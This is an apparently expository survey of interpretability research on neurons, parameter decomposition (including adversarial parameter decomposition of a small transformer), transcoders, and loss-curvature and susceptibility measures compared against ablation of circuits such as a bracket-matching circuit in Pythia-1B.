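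In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons add to a model's computation instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

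The 1% is a share of cases, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one use. In Shone and Dunlap's example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raises the probability of "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the same contribution in both cases, though the two facts are otherwise unrelated.

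### Why single-purpose neurons are not separate circuits

If most neurons have one main function, assumption 4 is easier to accept for MLP layers. An analyst could use neurons as the nodes of a graph without worrying that a rotation has hidden the real units. This would not help with attention heads or the residual stream, where such rotations leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

Assumptions 2 and 3 don't follow from neurons having clear jobs. The "John" neuron has a clear job, but it belongs to the circuits for two unrelated facts. Someone who deleted it to make the model forget the password tool could also damage its knowledge of the Gospels. In the town network, every neuron has a simple description, such as "on for any crossing on Street 3", but none of the 64 circuits has a neuron to itself. A neuron with a general job is more useful to a network than one with a narrow job, so more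 circuits are likely to use it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that fine-tuning reuses the functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so even a behaviour added later may use existing neurons.

Nanda raises a related worry in the Hindustan Times article, that understanding some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron, and descriptions of individual neurons leave out which combinations the network uses.

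Circuits that share a neuron may still be separable in parameter space. If signals for the password tool and the Gospel reach the "John" neuron along different directions, one could remove the first direction from the neuron's incoming weights and leave the second in place. If both signals arrive along the same direction, for instance because an earlier layer has combined them into a general signal for "John", no change to this neuron's weights can cut off one without the other. The neuron has the same function in both cases, so finding out whether the circuits are separable requires decomposing the weights and testing the components.

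## Dividing the weights into parts that add up to the whole

Parameter decomposition attempts this for a whole network. It writes the weight vector θ as a sum of other vectors in parameter space,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

where each P is a parameter component, a candidate for one of the network's mechanisms. There are endlessly many ways to split a vector, so Braun and colleagues add two conditions. Each input should need only a few of the components, and each component should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and its matrices have low rank.

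Each of these conditions rules out useless decompositions. If the parts did not have to add up to θ, they could come from a different network trained to produce the same outputs in another way. The weights of the individual neurons add up to θ, but an input may use many neurons, and listing them separately doesn't show which ones work together. The whole network, taken as one component, adds up to θ and is the only component any input needs, but it is not simple.

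Components can overlap and can outnumber a matrix's rows and columns, like the directions in Local Loss Landscape Decomposition. The method can therefore, in principle, separate circuits that share weights.

### From gradients to random removal

Braun and colleagues published the first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then sums the k components with the largest contributions and trains this partial sum to reproduce the network's output. Other loss terms keep the sum of all components close to the network's weights θ and push the components' matrices towards low rank.

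The attribution-based method was tested on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers thought they knew. One is the network from the previous section with five features and two hidden units. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has one column per feature, and these five columns are the natural mechanisms. Singular value decomposition could find at most two parts, because W has rank two. The attribution-based method found all five columns, with almost exactly the right directions but about 10% too short.

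A harder network computes x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so each function has to use several neurons and share them with other functions. The method again found a component for each function, including when the 50 neurons were split between two layers. To check the result, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at a time. The output changed a lot when they removed components for the active inputs, and hardly changed otherwise. Some components also partly computed a second function, more often in the two-layer network.

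*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) explains why the method did not scale to larger networks. Every component is as large as the network, so 10,000 components for a network of 28 million weights would require storing 280 billion numbers. The user has to choose k in advance, and only a narrow range of settings gives the right answer. Gradients are also often poor estimates of the effect of removing a component.

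Their stochastic method, from June 2025, avoids all three problems. It divides each weight matrix into subcomponents, rank-one matrices uvᵀ that take up far less memory than full components. Small trained networks predict how important each subcomponent is for each input, which makes k unnecessary. The method then weakens the unimportant subcomponents by random amounts and trains the weakened network to match the original output. It solved the earlier toy problems with almost no shortening, as well as a three-layer version that the attribution-based method had handled poorly. Bushnaq and colleagues reported in 2026 that Christensen and Riggs had used the method to find induction heads in a toy transformer and had applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small.

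The two methods gave different results for one matrix in the network with 100 functions. The attribution-based method divided the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. The stochastic method divided it into 50 subcomponents that nearly every input needed together, which makes them a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think a badly chosen k made the earlier result wrong. But their own method also split the matrix into about 100 parts when they set the penalty on needed subcomponents too high. They later traced most of this splitting to a technical flaw that let the multipliers fall below zero. So even in a toy network, the settings can affect where a computation appears to be located.

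### Adversarial Parameter Decomposition

In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the approach to a whole language model with adversarial Parameter Decomposition, or VPD. The model is a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a broad collection of text. They left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, and wrote each of the other 24 as

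W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ + Δ.

Each subcomponent reads the direction v and writes the direction u. The remainder Δ guarantees that the sum is exactly W.

A separate transformer, the causal importance function, reads the model's activations and gives every subcomponent a causal importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. A g of 0 means that removing all or part of the subcomponent at that position should leave the output unchanged, and a g of 1 means that all of it has to stay. Judging by its dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. With that much capacity, it could probably produce good predictions just by switching subcomponents on and off, so the training must not let it alone determine which ones are on.

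VPD therefore treats g only as a lower limit. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. With g = 1 the mask is always 1, with g = 0 it can take any value, and with g = 0.4 it lies between 0.4 and 1. The remainder Δ always has g = 0, so the model should work with or without it. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the causal importance function together to lower five loss terms.

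| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | changes in the model's predictions when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | changes in its predictions when a search chooses r to do as much damage as possible |
| Importance minimality | the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents and positions |
| Frequency minimality | subcomponents that many positions need |
| Remainder | the squared entries of Δ |

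The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.16, so bringing small values down to exactly zero reduces the penalty substantially.

The frequency term is included because a rank-one part can still do more than one thing. If two circuits write to the same direction u, their subcomponents add up to another rank-one matrix, as happens in the construction with 64 circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where one subcomponent seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether its activation was positive or negative. The term adds a penalty of about n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent needed at n positions. The penalty is 25.4 for one subcomponent needed at eight positions, but 18.6 in total for two needed at four positions each, so splitting lowers it.

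### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

VPD requires the model to still work when any combination of the unneeded subcomponents is removed, not only when all of them are. Suppose three subcomponents contribute 2, 5 and −5 to an output of 2. Removing the 5 and the −5 together leaves the output at 2, so a test that only removed both at once would count them as unneeded. Removing only the −5 changes the output to 7, so VPD has to count both as needed.

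The weaker test would also accept decompositions that have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a lookup table, with one component for each training input. One could build such a table for a large network from its outputs alone. In a small example, a network doubles its input with a single weight of 2, and its training inputs are 1 and 3. Each input gets its own component of 2, and a third component of −2 brings the total to 2. On each input, that input's own component gives the right answer and the other two can be removed. The stricter test rejects this decomposition, because switching on the component for 3 when the input is 1 raises the weight to 4 and doubles the output.

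Researchers also need the stricter condition if they want to combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the model's output on one text, and another set accounts for its output on a second text, the two sets together should still give the right output on both.

Nobody can test every combination, and random ones miss the worst cases. If 50 unneeded subcomponents each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, random masks typically produce an error of about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that subtract produces an error of 5. VPD looks for such cases by gradient ascent, changing r in small steps that increase the error. When Bushnaq and colleagues left this search out of training, they found masks that made the decomposed model worse than random guessing.

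However, no network with superposition could pass the strictest form of the test. The 100 small contributions might be interference from inactive circuits, which is harmless as long as it mostly cancels. An adversary that could choose new masks for every text could always prevent this cancellation by keeping only the interference of one sign. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch. Because interference varies from text to text, this directs the search towards faults that recur. They have no firm rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest considering what people would realistically remove.

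### How well the parts reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000. On average, a token position needs 205 of these, or about nine per matrix, although each matrix could have a rank of up to 768.

They measured the model's loss on new text under different masks to see how much of the model these parts capture. They also reported how far through training the original model was when it first reached the same loss, a measure called pretraining compute recovered.

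| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, without the remainder Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A loss of 2.94 is further from 2.71 than it looks, because later improvements take much more training. The original model had reached 2.94 after less than an eighth of its training. The parts that VPD marks as needed therefore account for much of what the model learned early but omit much of what it learned later. By the same measure, dropping even the small remainder is equivalent to losing 18% of the training compute.

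The results under adversarial removal are weaker. After 20 steps of search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the masked model and the original was 0.83, and the masked model's text was still not complete nonsense. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8. A longer search thus finds sets of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal makes the model confidently wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable, though they don't expect it to be complete.

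VPD did not use more subcomponents when more were available. When the decomposition was repeated with between half and four times as many available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. A method that was building a lookup table would have used the extra subcomponents.

### The comparison with transcoders

Transcoders are networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model with either transcoders or the needed VPD subcomponents. When they trained the transcoders in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations, VPD gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them.

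But the comparison was uneven because only VPD had been trained on the model's final predictions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final predictions too, VPD's advantage disappeared. They trained three versions of the transcoders. In the first, each transcoder received the original model's activations. In the second, it received activations that included the errors of the transcoders before it. In the third, each transcoder was trained alone, with the model's other layers unchanged. They tested every version under all three conditions.

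| Replacement for the MLP layers | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested under other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for but did worse under others. Those trained one layer at a time held up best, though their errors still built up when all four replaced their layers together. The other two versions did very badly, apparently because they had learned to correct for each other's errors, or to rely on there being none, instead of copying what each layer does. For finding circuits in the weights, VPD's stability matters more than the lowest loss. Its subcomponents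 are pieces of the model's own matrices, whereas a transcoder's units have separate weights and no location in the original parameter space.

VPD subcomponents were about as interpretable as ordinary transcoder units. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model sets of texts in which all but one activated a given part, and asked it to find the exception. It did about equally well for both kinds of part, once the researchers ignored very small values of g.

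### Attention functions spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time. VPD instead stacks the query matrices of all six heads in a layer into one matrix, and does the same for the keys. A query subcomponent then reads a single direction v from the residual stream and writes a vector u that has a section for each head. How strongly head h looks from token t back to token s is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent c and one key subcomponent d:

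score = Σ (v_c · x_t) (u_c · R u_d) (v_d · x_s).

Here x_t and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two tokens, the middle factor uses only head h's sections of u_c and u_d, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Each pair can therefore perform the same function in several heads at once, more strongly in some than in others.

One head in the model's second attention layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so an analyst would normally call it the previous-token head. VPD attributes this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both of which are needed for nearly every token. Together they direct attention towards nearby tokens in most of the layer's heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had paid much attention to them. Removing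 any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

This ablation is the important evidence, because the spread of the subcomponents' weights over the heads shows little by itself. VPD's subcomponents span all heads unless training happens to shrink the sections for some heads to nothing. The computation may be split across heads because each head can copy only a limited amount of information. The heads seem to read mostly different parts of the residual stream, although the measurements supporting this are weak.

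The same query subcomponent takes part in another behaviour. Paired with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, it makes heads attend back to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. The two behaviours use different key subcomponents but share the query subcomponent, so removing it to stop one behaviour would disturb the other.

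A third example is mostly confined to two attention heads. One query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and matters mainly when "it" or "there" came earlier. It interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". The detector is crude, since attention from a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence can trigger it.

In these cases a function can have its own direction, or pair of directions, in parameter space without having its own attention head. A circuit search that treats whole heads as units would find several heads involved in attending to earlier tokens, but would miss that a single pair of subcomponents controls all of them.

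### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for the subcomponents that the model needs for single predictions. For example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importance values for this prediction alone, which drops any subcomponent the prediction does not need.

When this training included no random or adversarial removal, six subcomponents remained. Two detect the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. The other four carry information about the princess's gender from one position to the next. On their own, these six give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. They also work when "lady" replaces "princess".

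The six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they are not the whole circuit, because they don't counteract the other parts of the model that would make different words more likely. When an adversary was free to choose masks for the other subcomponents, the probability of the answer fell below 0.0005. When Bushnaq and colleagues included adversarial removal in the training, 150 subcomponents were left, and the probability under adversarial masks was 0.443.

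For "The prince lost", the same procedure kept 160 subcomponents, of which 95 also appear at the same positions in the graph for the princess. These 95 include the parts that recognise the verb but not the parts that carry femaleness. The smaller graph for the prince again had six subcomponents, and when those six ran on the sentence about the princess, the model predicted "his". So "his" seems to be the model's default, which evidence of a female subject overrides.

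The gap between six and 150 is relevant to many circuits from earlier research. A mask like the one Csordás and colleagues trained removes everything outside the circuit at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues think such circuits are unlikely to survive adversarial removal. They also trained a graph of 14 subcomponents with random masks, and it failed as badly as the graph of six. A small circuit found with masks like these may still show a main route from input to output, but it is a poor guide to everything the prediction depends on.

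### Editing emoticons

If a subcomponent has one function, changing it should alter one behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on emoticons. They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. When they replaced the write direction of one of these with a direction that strongly predicts the letter "o", the model tended to finish its emoticons as surprised faces.

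Bushnaq and colleagues compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank change to a model's weights. A LoRA change trained on ten examples disturbed nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but the rest of the text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less. They call their example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

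The edit is still more informative than the successful edits to Qwen, because the decomposition had identified the subcomponent's role beforehand. It supports the claim that this subcomponent reads a direction fairly specific to emoticons, but it does not show that emoticon prediction is located there. The edit left the other five subcomponents unchanged, and the new write direction outweighed them.

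### Are these the network's own parts?

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and VPD's training rewards parts that few inputs need. This makes finding modularity partly circular, but the method can still fail. If every computation used all the weights, VPD could not give most subcomponents a low importance without ruining the predictions. It is therefore some evidence for this kind of modularity that 205 subcomponents per token reproduce much of the model, though the losses and weak robustness described above limit that evidence. Decomposing an untrained network of the same shape would show how much of the sparsity comes from learning, as shuffling the weights did for clusters in the wiring.

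Separate runs also find different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28. A score of 1 would mean the same direction in parameter space, and untrained subcomponents score 0.01. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so the similarity of two subcomponents is the product of the similarities of their read and write vectors. These averaged about 0.5 each, so moderate differences in both vectors produce a large difference between the matrices. Ordinary transcoders scored 0.61 to 0.81 between runs, and transcoders trained on the final predictions scored 0.35 to 0.44.

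This comparison covers only geometry, and the parts found in two runs might match more closely in function than in direction. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that networks are so degenerate that many different decompositions could be equally faithful. If so, a computation occupies a certain direction only relative to a particular decomposition, much as the location of the XOR circuit depended on the criterion used to choose the circuit.

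A subcomponent also lies in a single matrix, while most circuits run through several. To get full parameter components, one has to group subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues do this by looking for the grouping with the shortest description. With k groups, the cost is

Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of token positions that need group i, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it, and α is a constant that the user picks. Merging two subcomponents saves space when the same tokens tend to need both, and wastes it when tokens need only one. If there are 10,000 groups, α is 10, and both subcomponents are needed equally often, merging them pays if at least 60% of the tokens that need one also need the other.

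One resulting group consists of subcomponents for left angle brackets in the value matrices of two layers. But the procedure compares only subcomponents needed at the same token position, so it could miss an induction circuit, whose parts work at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analysis. VPD is therefore better at finding pieces of circuits than at showing which pieces belong together.

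What remains is how strongly the parts are coupled (assumption 3). Removing unneeded parts in any combination already tests this in one way, and with much larger changes to the weights than the Hessian describes. It doesn't test how the needed parts affect each other. When two subcomponents feed the same neuron, the neuron's nonlinearity can make the effect of one depend on the other. Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to measure this in the matrices that lead into the MLP neurons. For subcomponents c and d, they compute

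I(c, d) = (Σ |u_c| |u_d| / Σ u_c²) × (Σ |a_c| |a_d| / Σ a_c²).

The sums in the first factor run over neurons, and those in the second run over token positions. Here a is a subcomponent's activation multiplied by its causal importance, so it is zero wherever the subcomponent isn't needed. I(c, c) is always 1. I(c, d) is 0 if c and d write to different neurons or if they are never both needed on the same token. If d writes to the same neurons as c at half the strength, and the two are equally active on the same tokens, I(c, d) is 0.5 and I(d, c) is 2, because c has more influence on those neurons.

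In the first layer, most values were far below 1. Many of the large ones occurred within groups or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. This roughly fits weakly coupled circuits with some shared parts. One reason to expect weak coupling is that unrelated circuits that interacted at the neurons would interfere with each other's results.

The second layer had many more strong interactions. It also used only 848 subcomponents, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in the other layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that VPD decomposed it badly. They call this measure of interaction crude because it shows where two subcomponents could interfere but not how much the interference changes the model's predictions.

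## Comparing the shape of the loss with circuits found by intervention

To test whether coupling in the weights matters for a model's predictions, researchers need a circuit whose parts they have already identified another way. Ji and colleagues located one in Pythia-1B by interventions alone. They then measured the curvature of the loss around the weights of all 144 components, at 154 points in training, and compared it with the effects of ablating those components. The architecture fixes the components in advance, so the study can test whether the two measures agree about them but cannot find the boundaries between circuits.

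### A circuit for matching brackets

The model reads a string of nested brackets and, wherever a closing bracket comes next, has to predict its type. It must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. A simple algorithm does this by keeping the open brackets in a stack. It adds each new one to the top, removes the top one when it closes, and predicts the partner of whichever is on top. The algorithm determines exactly what the stack contains at every position, so researchers can check whether the model represents those contents.

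Pythia-1B only partly learned this task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its wrong predictions were opening brackets, which the rules usually allow at that point. When only the four closing brackets were compared, it ranked the correct one first 86% of the time.

Ji and colleagues removed each component in turn. They then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. After further tests, they assigned 26 components to five stages (layers count from 0):

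1. The MLP and all eight heads in layer 0 encode the current token.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in layers 1 to 5 update the stack.
3. Five heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 read off the type of bracket required.
4. The MLP in layer 11 turns this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The best evidence for this circuit comes from the second stage. Ji and colleagues found 24 directions in the residual stream that represent the stack, and removed them from what the stage's components write. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The account is incomplete, though, because the model kept 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when 24 components could write only along directions for the token, the stack, the position and the answer.

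Some components of the circuit push the model away from the right answer. Stopping any one of the last three MLPs from writing along the answer directions raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The roles of components also changed during training. On a version of the task with two types of bracket, removing head 4 of layer 7 hurt performance at step 1,000 but improved it at step 32,000, by which time head 2 of the same layer had become useful.

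### Why curvature and ablation should agree

To measure curvature, Ji and colleagues changed the weights of one component by small random amounts, in proportion to the typical size of the weights in each matrix. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions. For changes of size r, its average is

r²A + r⁴B + …

Odd powers of r cancel because every change is as likely as its opposite. A is half the trace of the component's Fisher information, that is, half the sum of the curvatures along the component's weights. Below, "Fisher trace" refers to A. B describes how far the divergence departs from a parabola.

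A component's weights affect the predictions only through the component's output. Changing the weights therefore gives the same predictions as keeping the original weights and replacing the output with the one the new weights would produce. Ablation also replaces the output, so the shape of the loss and the effect of ablation both depend on how the rest of the model responds to a change in that output.

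For example, suppose a component's output is x₁ + x₂, where each term is proportional to one weight, and the rest of the model multiplies this output by s. If the divergence is half the squared change in the result, then

effect of ablation = ½ s² (x₁ + x₂)² and A = ½ s² (x₁² + x₂²).

If later components come to rely twice as much on this output, s doubles and both quantities quadruple. But A can be positive even when ablation has no effect. With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = −3, the output is zero, so ablating it changes nothing, but A is 9s² because changing either weight alone would make the output nonzero.

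### What rose and fell together

At the end of training, components with more curvature tended to matter more under ablation. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.64 over all components, 0.51 among heads and 0.80 among MLPs.

The comparison across training is more demanding. For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated changes in Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in ablation effect, adjusting for the model's loss on the task, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51 across all components.

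However, most of this agreement comes from trends across the whole model that both curvature and ablation effects follow, rather than from anything specific to the component. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's ablation effect with the median effect across the model, and 0.26 when they replaced it with the effect of a random other component. A rise in one component's Fisher trace is therefore weak evidence that this component has taken on a new role.

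Two other measures were more specific. The gain curvature shows how fast the predictions change as the component's whole output is scaled. An estimate of the learning coefficient counts the directions in the component's parameter space whose curvature exceeds a threshold.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own ablation effect | The same, for the 26 circuit components | Correlation with the model-wide median effect |
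|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gain curvature | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Count of directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Ablation scales an output down to zero, and gain curvature describes the effect of scaling it down slightly, so the 0.97 association mainly shows that the effect of a small change predicts that of a large one in the same direction. This is useful for checking that local measurements hold for larger changes, but it provides little information about the other directions in the component's weights. Once Ji and colleagues adjusted for gain curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation (0.07).

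The count of constrained directions correlates with ablation effects among the 118 components outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all among the 26 inside it, where a search for circuits would need it most. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained, which raises the Fisher trace but not the count.

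The count also depends on the threshold. Over the range tested, lowering the threshold tenfold made the count about four times as large, and the count never levelled off. There is therefore no clear gap between the curvatures of a component that matter and the rest. This is a problem for spectral methods, which need gaps between eigenvalues.

A component's role is also hard to read from its curvature because learning elsewhere in the model can change that curvature. To find out which weights had changed a component's Fisher trace, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from the next sampled checkpoint. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the changes, earlier layers for 35%, and the rest of the model, mostly later layers, for 44%. Late in training, the Fisher trace rose in most components, almost entirely because their input changed.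 Changes to their own weights alone would typically have lowered it.

### Groups and pairs

Coupling matters most where several components share a function, as the eight heads in layer 0 did for part of training. At step 32,000, removing all eight lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, from about 3.55, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, removing all eight lowered it by 1.56 and the individual effects added up to 1.33, so the heads had become much less redundant.

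The Fisher traces did not reveal this. Changes in their sum tracked changes in the sum of the single ablation effects (0.71) but not in the effect of removing all eight heads (0.03). A joint measurement of curvature can detect some coupling, because directions shared between heads make the group's learning coefficient smaller than the sum of the heads' own. It was 5.8% smaller at the end of training, but only about 2% smaller at step 32,000, when the heads were far more redundant, and that 2% was within the sampling error. The measure also tends to rise with the curvature, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, the effects of small changes to the weights did little to predict the effect of removing all the heads at once.

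For pairs of components, Ji and colleagues looked for coupling that the off-diagonal block of the Fisher information misses, in which changing one component alters the effect of the other. They give an example with eight possible outputs, one for each combination of x, y and z equal to 1 or −1, and the scores

a x + b y + κ a b z.

Here a and b are the strengths of two components, measured from their normal values, and κ is the strength of an interaction between them. The divergence from the original predictions is

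log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab).

The Fisher information at a = b = 0 is the identity matrix for every value of κ, so the two components look uncoupled. Ablating a component sets its parameter, a or b, to −1. Ablating one component raises the loss by 0.43. Ablating both raises it by 0.87 if κ is 0, but by 2.19 if κ is 2.

The interaction curvature of a pair is the squared size of this mixed effect, after subtracting whatever the components' separate effects could produce. In the example it equals κ². Ji and colleagues compared it with the part of a joint ablation's effect that can't be predicted by adding the effects of the two single ablations, or by a model whose scores respond linearly to each component. They studied 43 pairs from the circuit, 28 of them among the heads in layer 0, and 43 control pairs matched for component type and distance between layers.

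Over the course of training, the median correlation for circuit pairs was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three fresh sets of strings, after adjustment for the Fisher information, the loss and the training step, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs. The result is probably not an accident, because it persisted when the researchers resampled the checkpoints or left out any one component. But it is small, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the remaining variation in rank. Before the adjustments, the correlations for the same pairs were between 0.44 and 0.56, so most of the apparent agreement came from factors other than the interaction. The comparison also does not show how well the off-diagonal Fisher block alone would predict joint ablations, because the researchers deliberately removed its contribution.

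This gives only limited support to the idea that assumption 3 can be checked near the trained weights. Local measurements give some information about which components depend on each other, but not enough to replace removing those components together.

### How far the comparison reaches

The results come from one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, the correlation between curvature and ablation was 0.64 on the artificial strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. Among heads, the correlation on natural text was slightly negative. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings.

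The choice of units also matters. When the researchers changed all weights by equal absolute amounts instead of in proportion to their typical size, the correlation rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. They also used smaller changes in that test, which may explain part of the rise. But the units would be expected to have some effect, because rescaling weights can change the curvature of a network's loss without changing its behaviour.

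Ji and colleagues traced the effects of random weight changes in two parts of the circuit, which is the closest the study came to looking inside a component. In a head in layer 14, keeping only the part of the altered output that lay along three answer directions reproduced about two-thirds of the change in the model's predictions. Random sets of 94 directions reproduced 3% to 4%. In the layer 11 MLP, the answer directions did no better than much larger random sets. So for one head, disturbances to the weights affect this task mostly through three directions in its output. The experiment did not address which weights affect the output along those directions, or whether those weights do anything else.

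### How components respond to a change in the data

Ablation and curvature both start from a behaviour the researcher has chosen. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, proposed a measure called susceptibility, which can cover thousands of behaviours at once. It measures how a component responds when one kind of training example gets slightly more weight.

The measure uses random samples of weight settings near the trained ones, with settings of low loss more likely. Leaving aside a term that keeps the samples near the trained weights, the probability of a setting w is proportional to exp(−cL(w)), where L is the average loss and c sets how strongly the samples favour low loss. Now give one example, a token y in a context x, a little extra weight h. If ℓ(w) is the loss on that example, L becomes L + h(ℓ − L), and the probability of each setting changes by a factor of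 about 1 − ch(ℓ − L), apart from a constant. The average of any quantity φ(w) then changes by −ch times the covariance of φ with ℓ − L. Dividing by ch gives the susceptibility,

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L).

No retraining is needed, because the covariance comes from samples for the original data. For a component such as an attention head, φ is the rise in average loss when only that component's weights change.

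Suppose two equally likely changes to a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.1 and 0.3, and raise the loss on "Lovelace" after a repeated "Ada" by 0.5 and 2.5. The change that damages the head more also damages this prediction more, and χ is −0.09. If the same changes raise the loss on another token by 0.2 and 0.1, χ for that token is +0.015. After subtracting each head's average χ, Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it.

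They tested this on a transformer with three million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLPs. They took 20,000 tokens in context from each of several datasets and computed every head's susceptibility to every token. This gives a table for each layer, with a row per token and a column per head. They then used principal component analysis to find combinations of heads that respond together and the tokens those heads respond to.

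The first principal component accounted for 95% of the variance in layer 0 and 99% in layer 1. All heads contributed to it about equally, and it mainly distinguished the beginnings of words from their endings. The second component separated the heads, with positive values for two previous-token heads and one current-token head in layer 0, and for the two induction heads in layer 1. Earlier work had identified these five heads as the model's induction circuit. Across tokens, the second component distinguished repeated sequences from word endings.

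The second component accounted for only 1.83% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.39% in layer 1, but its division of the heads is unlikely to be a coincidence. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and the division was right in both layers. Baker and colleagues also found the induction circuit in the second component in all four models they trained from different random starts. The third component was less clear. It had some connection with closing brackets, and its positive heads included three that earlier work had linked to matching them.

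This is better evidence of discovery than the Pythia-1B comparison, because the analysis did not use prior information about which heads belonged together. Identifying the group as the induction circuit still required earlier ablation work. Each column was a whole head, so the analysis could sort heads into groups but could not find a circuit that occupies part of a head. Baker and colleagues also analysed each layer separately, so the link between the two halves of the circuit comes from the tokens they respond to, not from a measurement of how the heads interact.

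Baker and colleagues compared susceptibility with ablation for two heads and two datasets. A head's susceptibility to a token had almost no correlation with the change in loss on that token after ablation. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, which may be right, since the groupings make sense. But it also means that a large susceptibility does not show that the prediction depends on the head, so susceptibility can't replace ablation.

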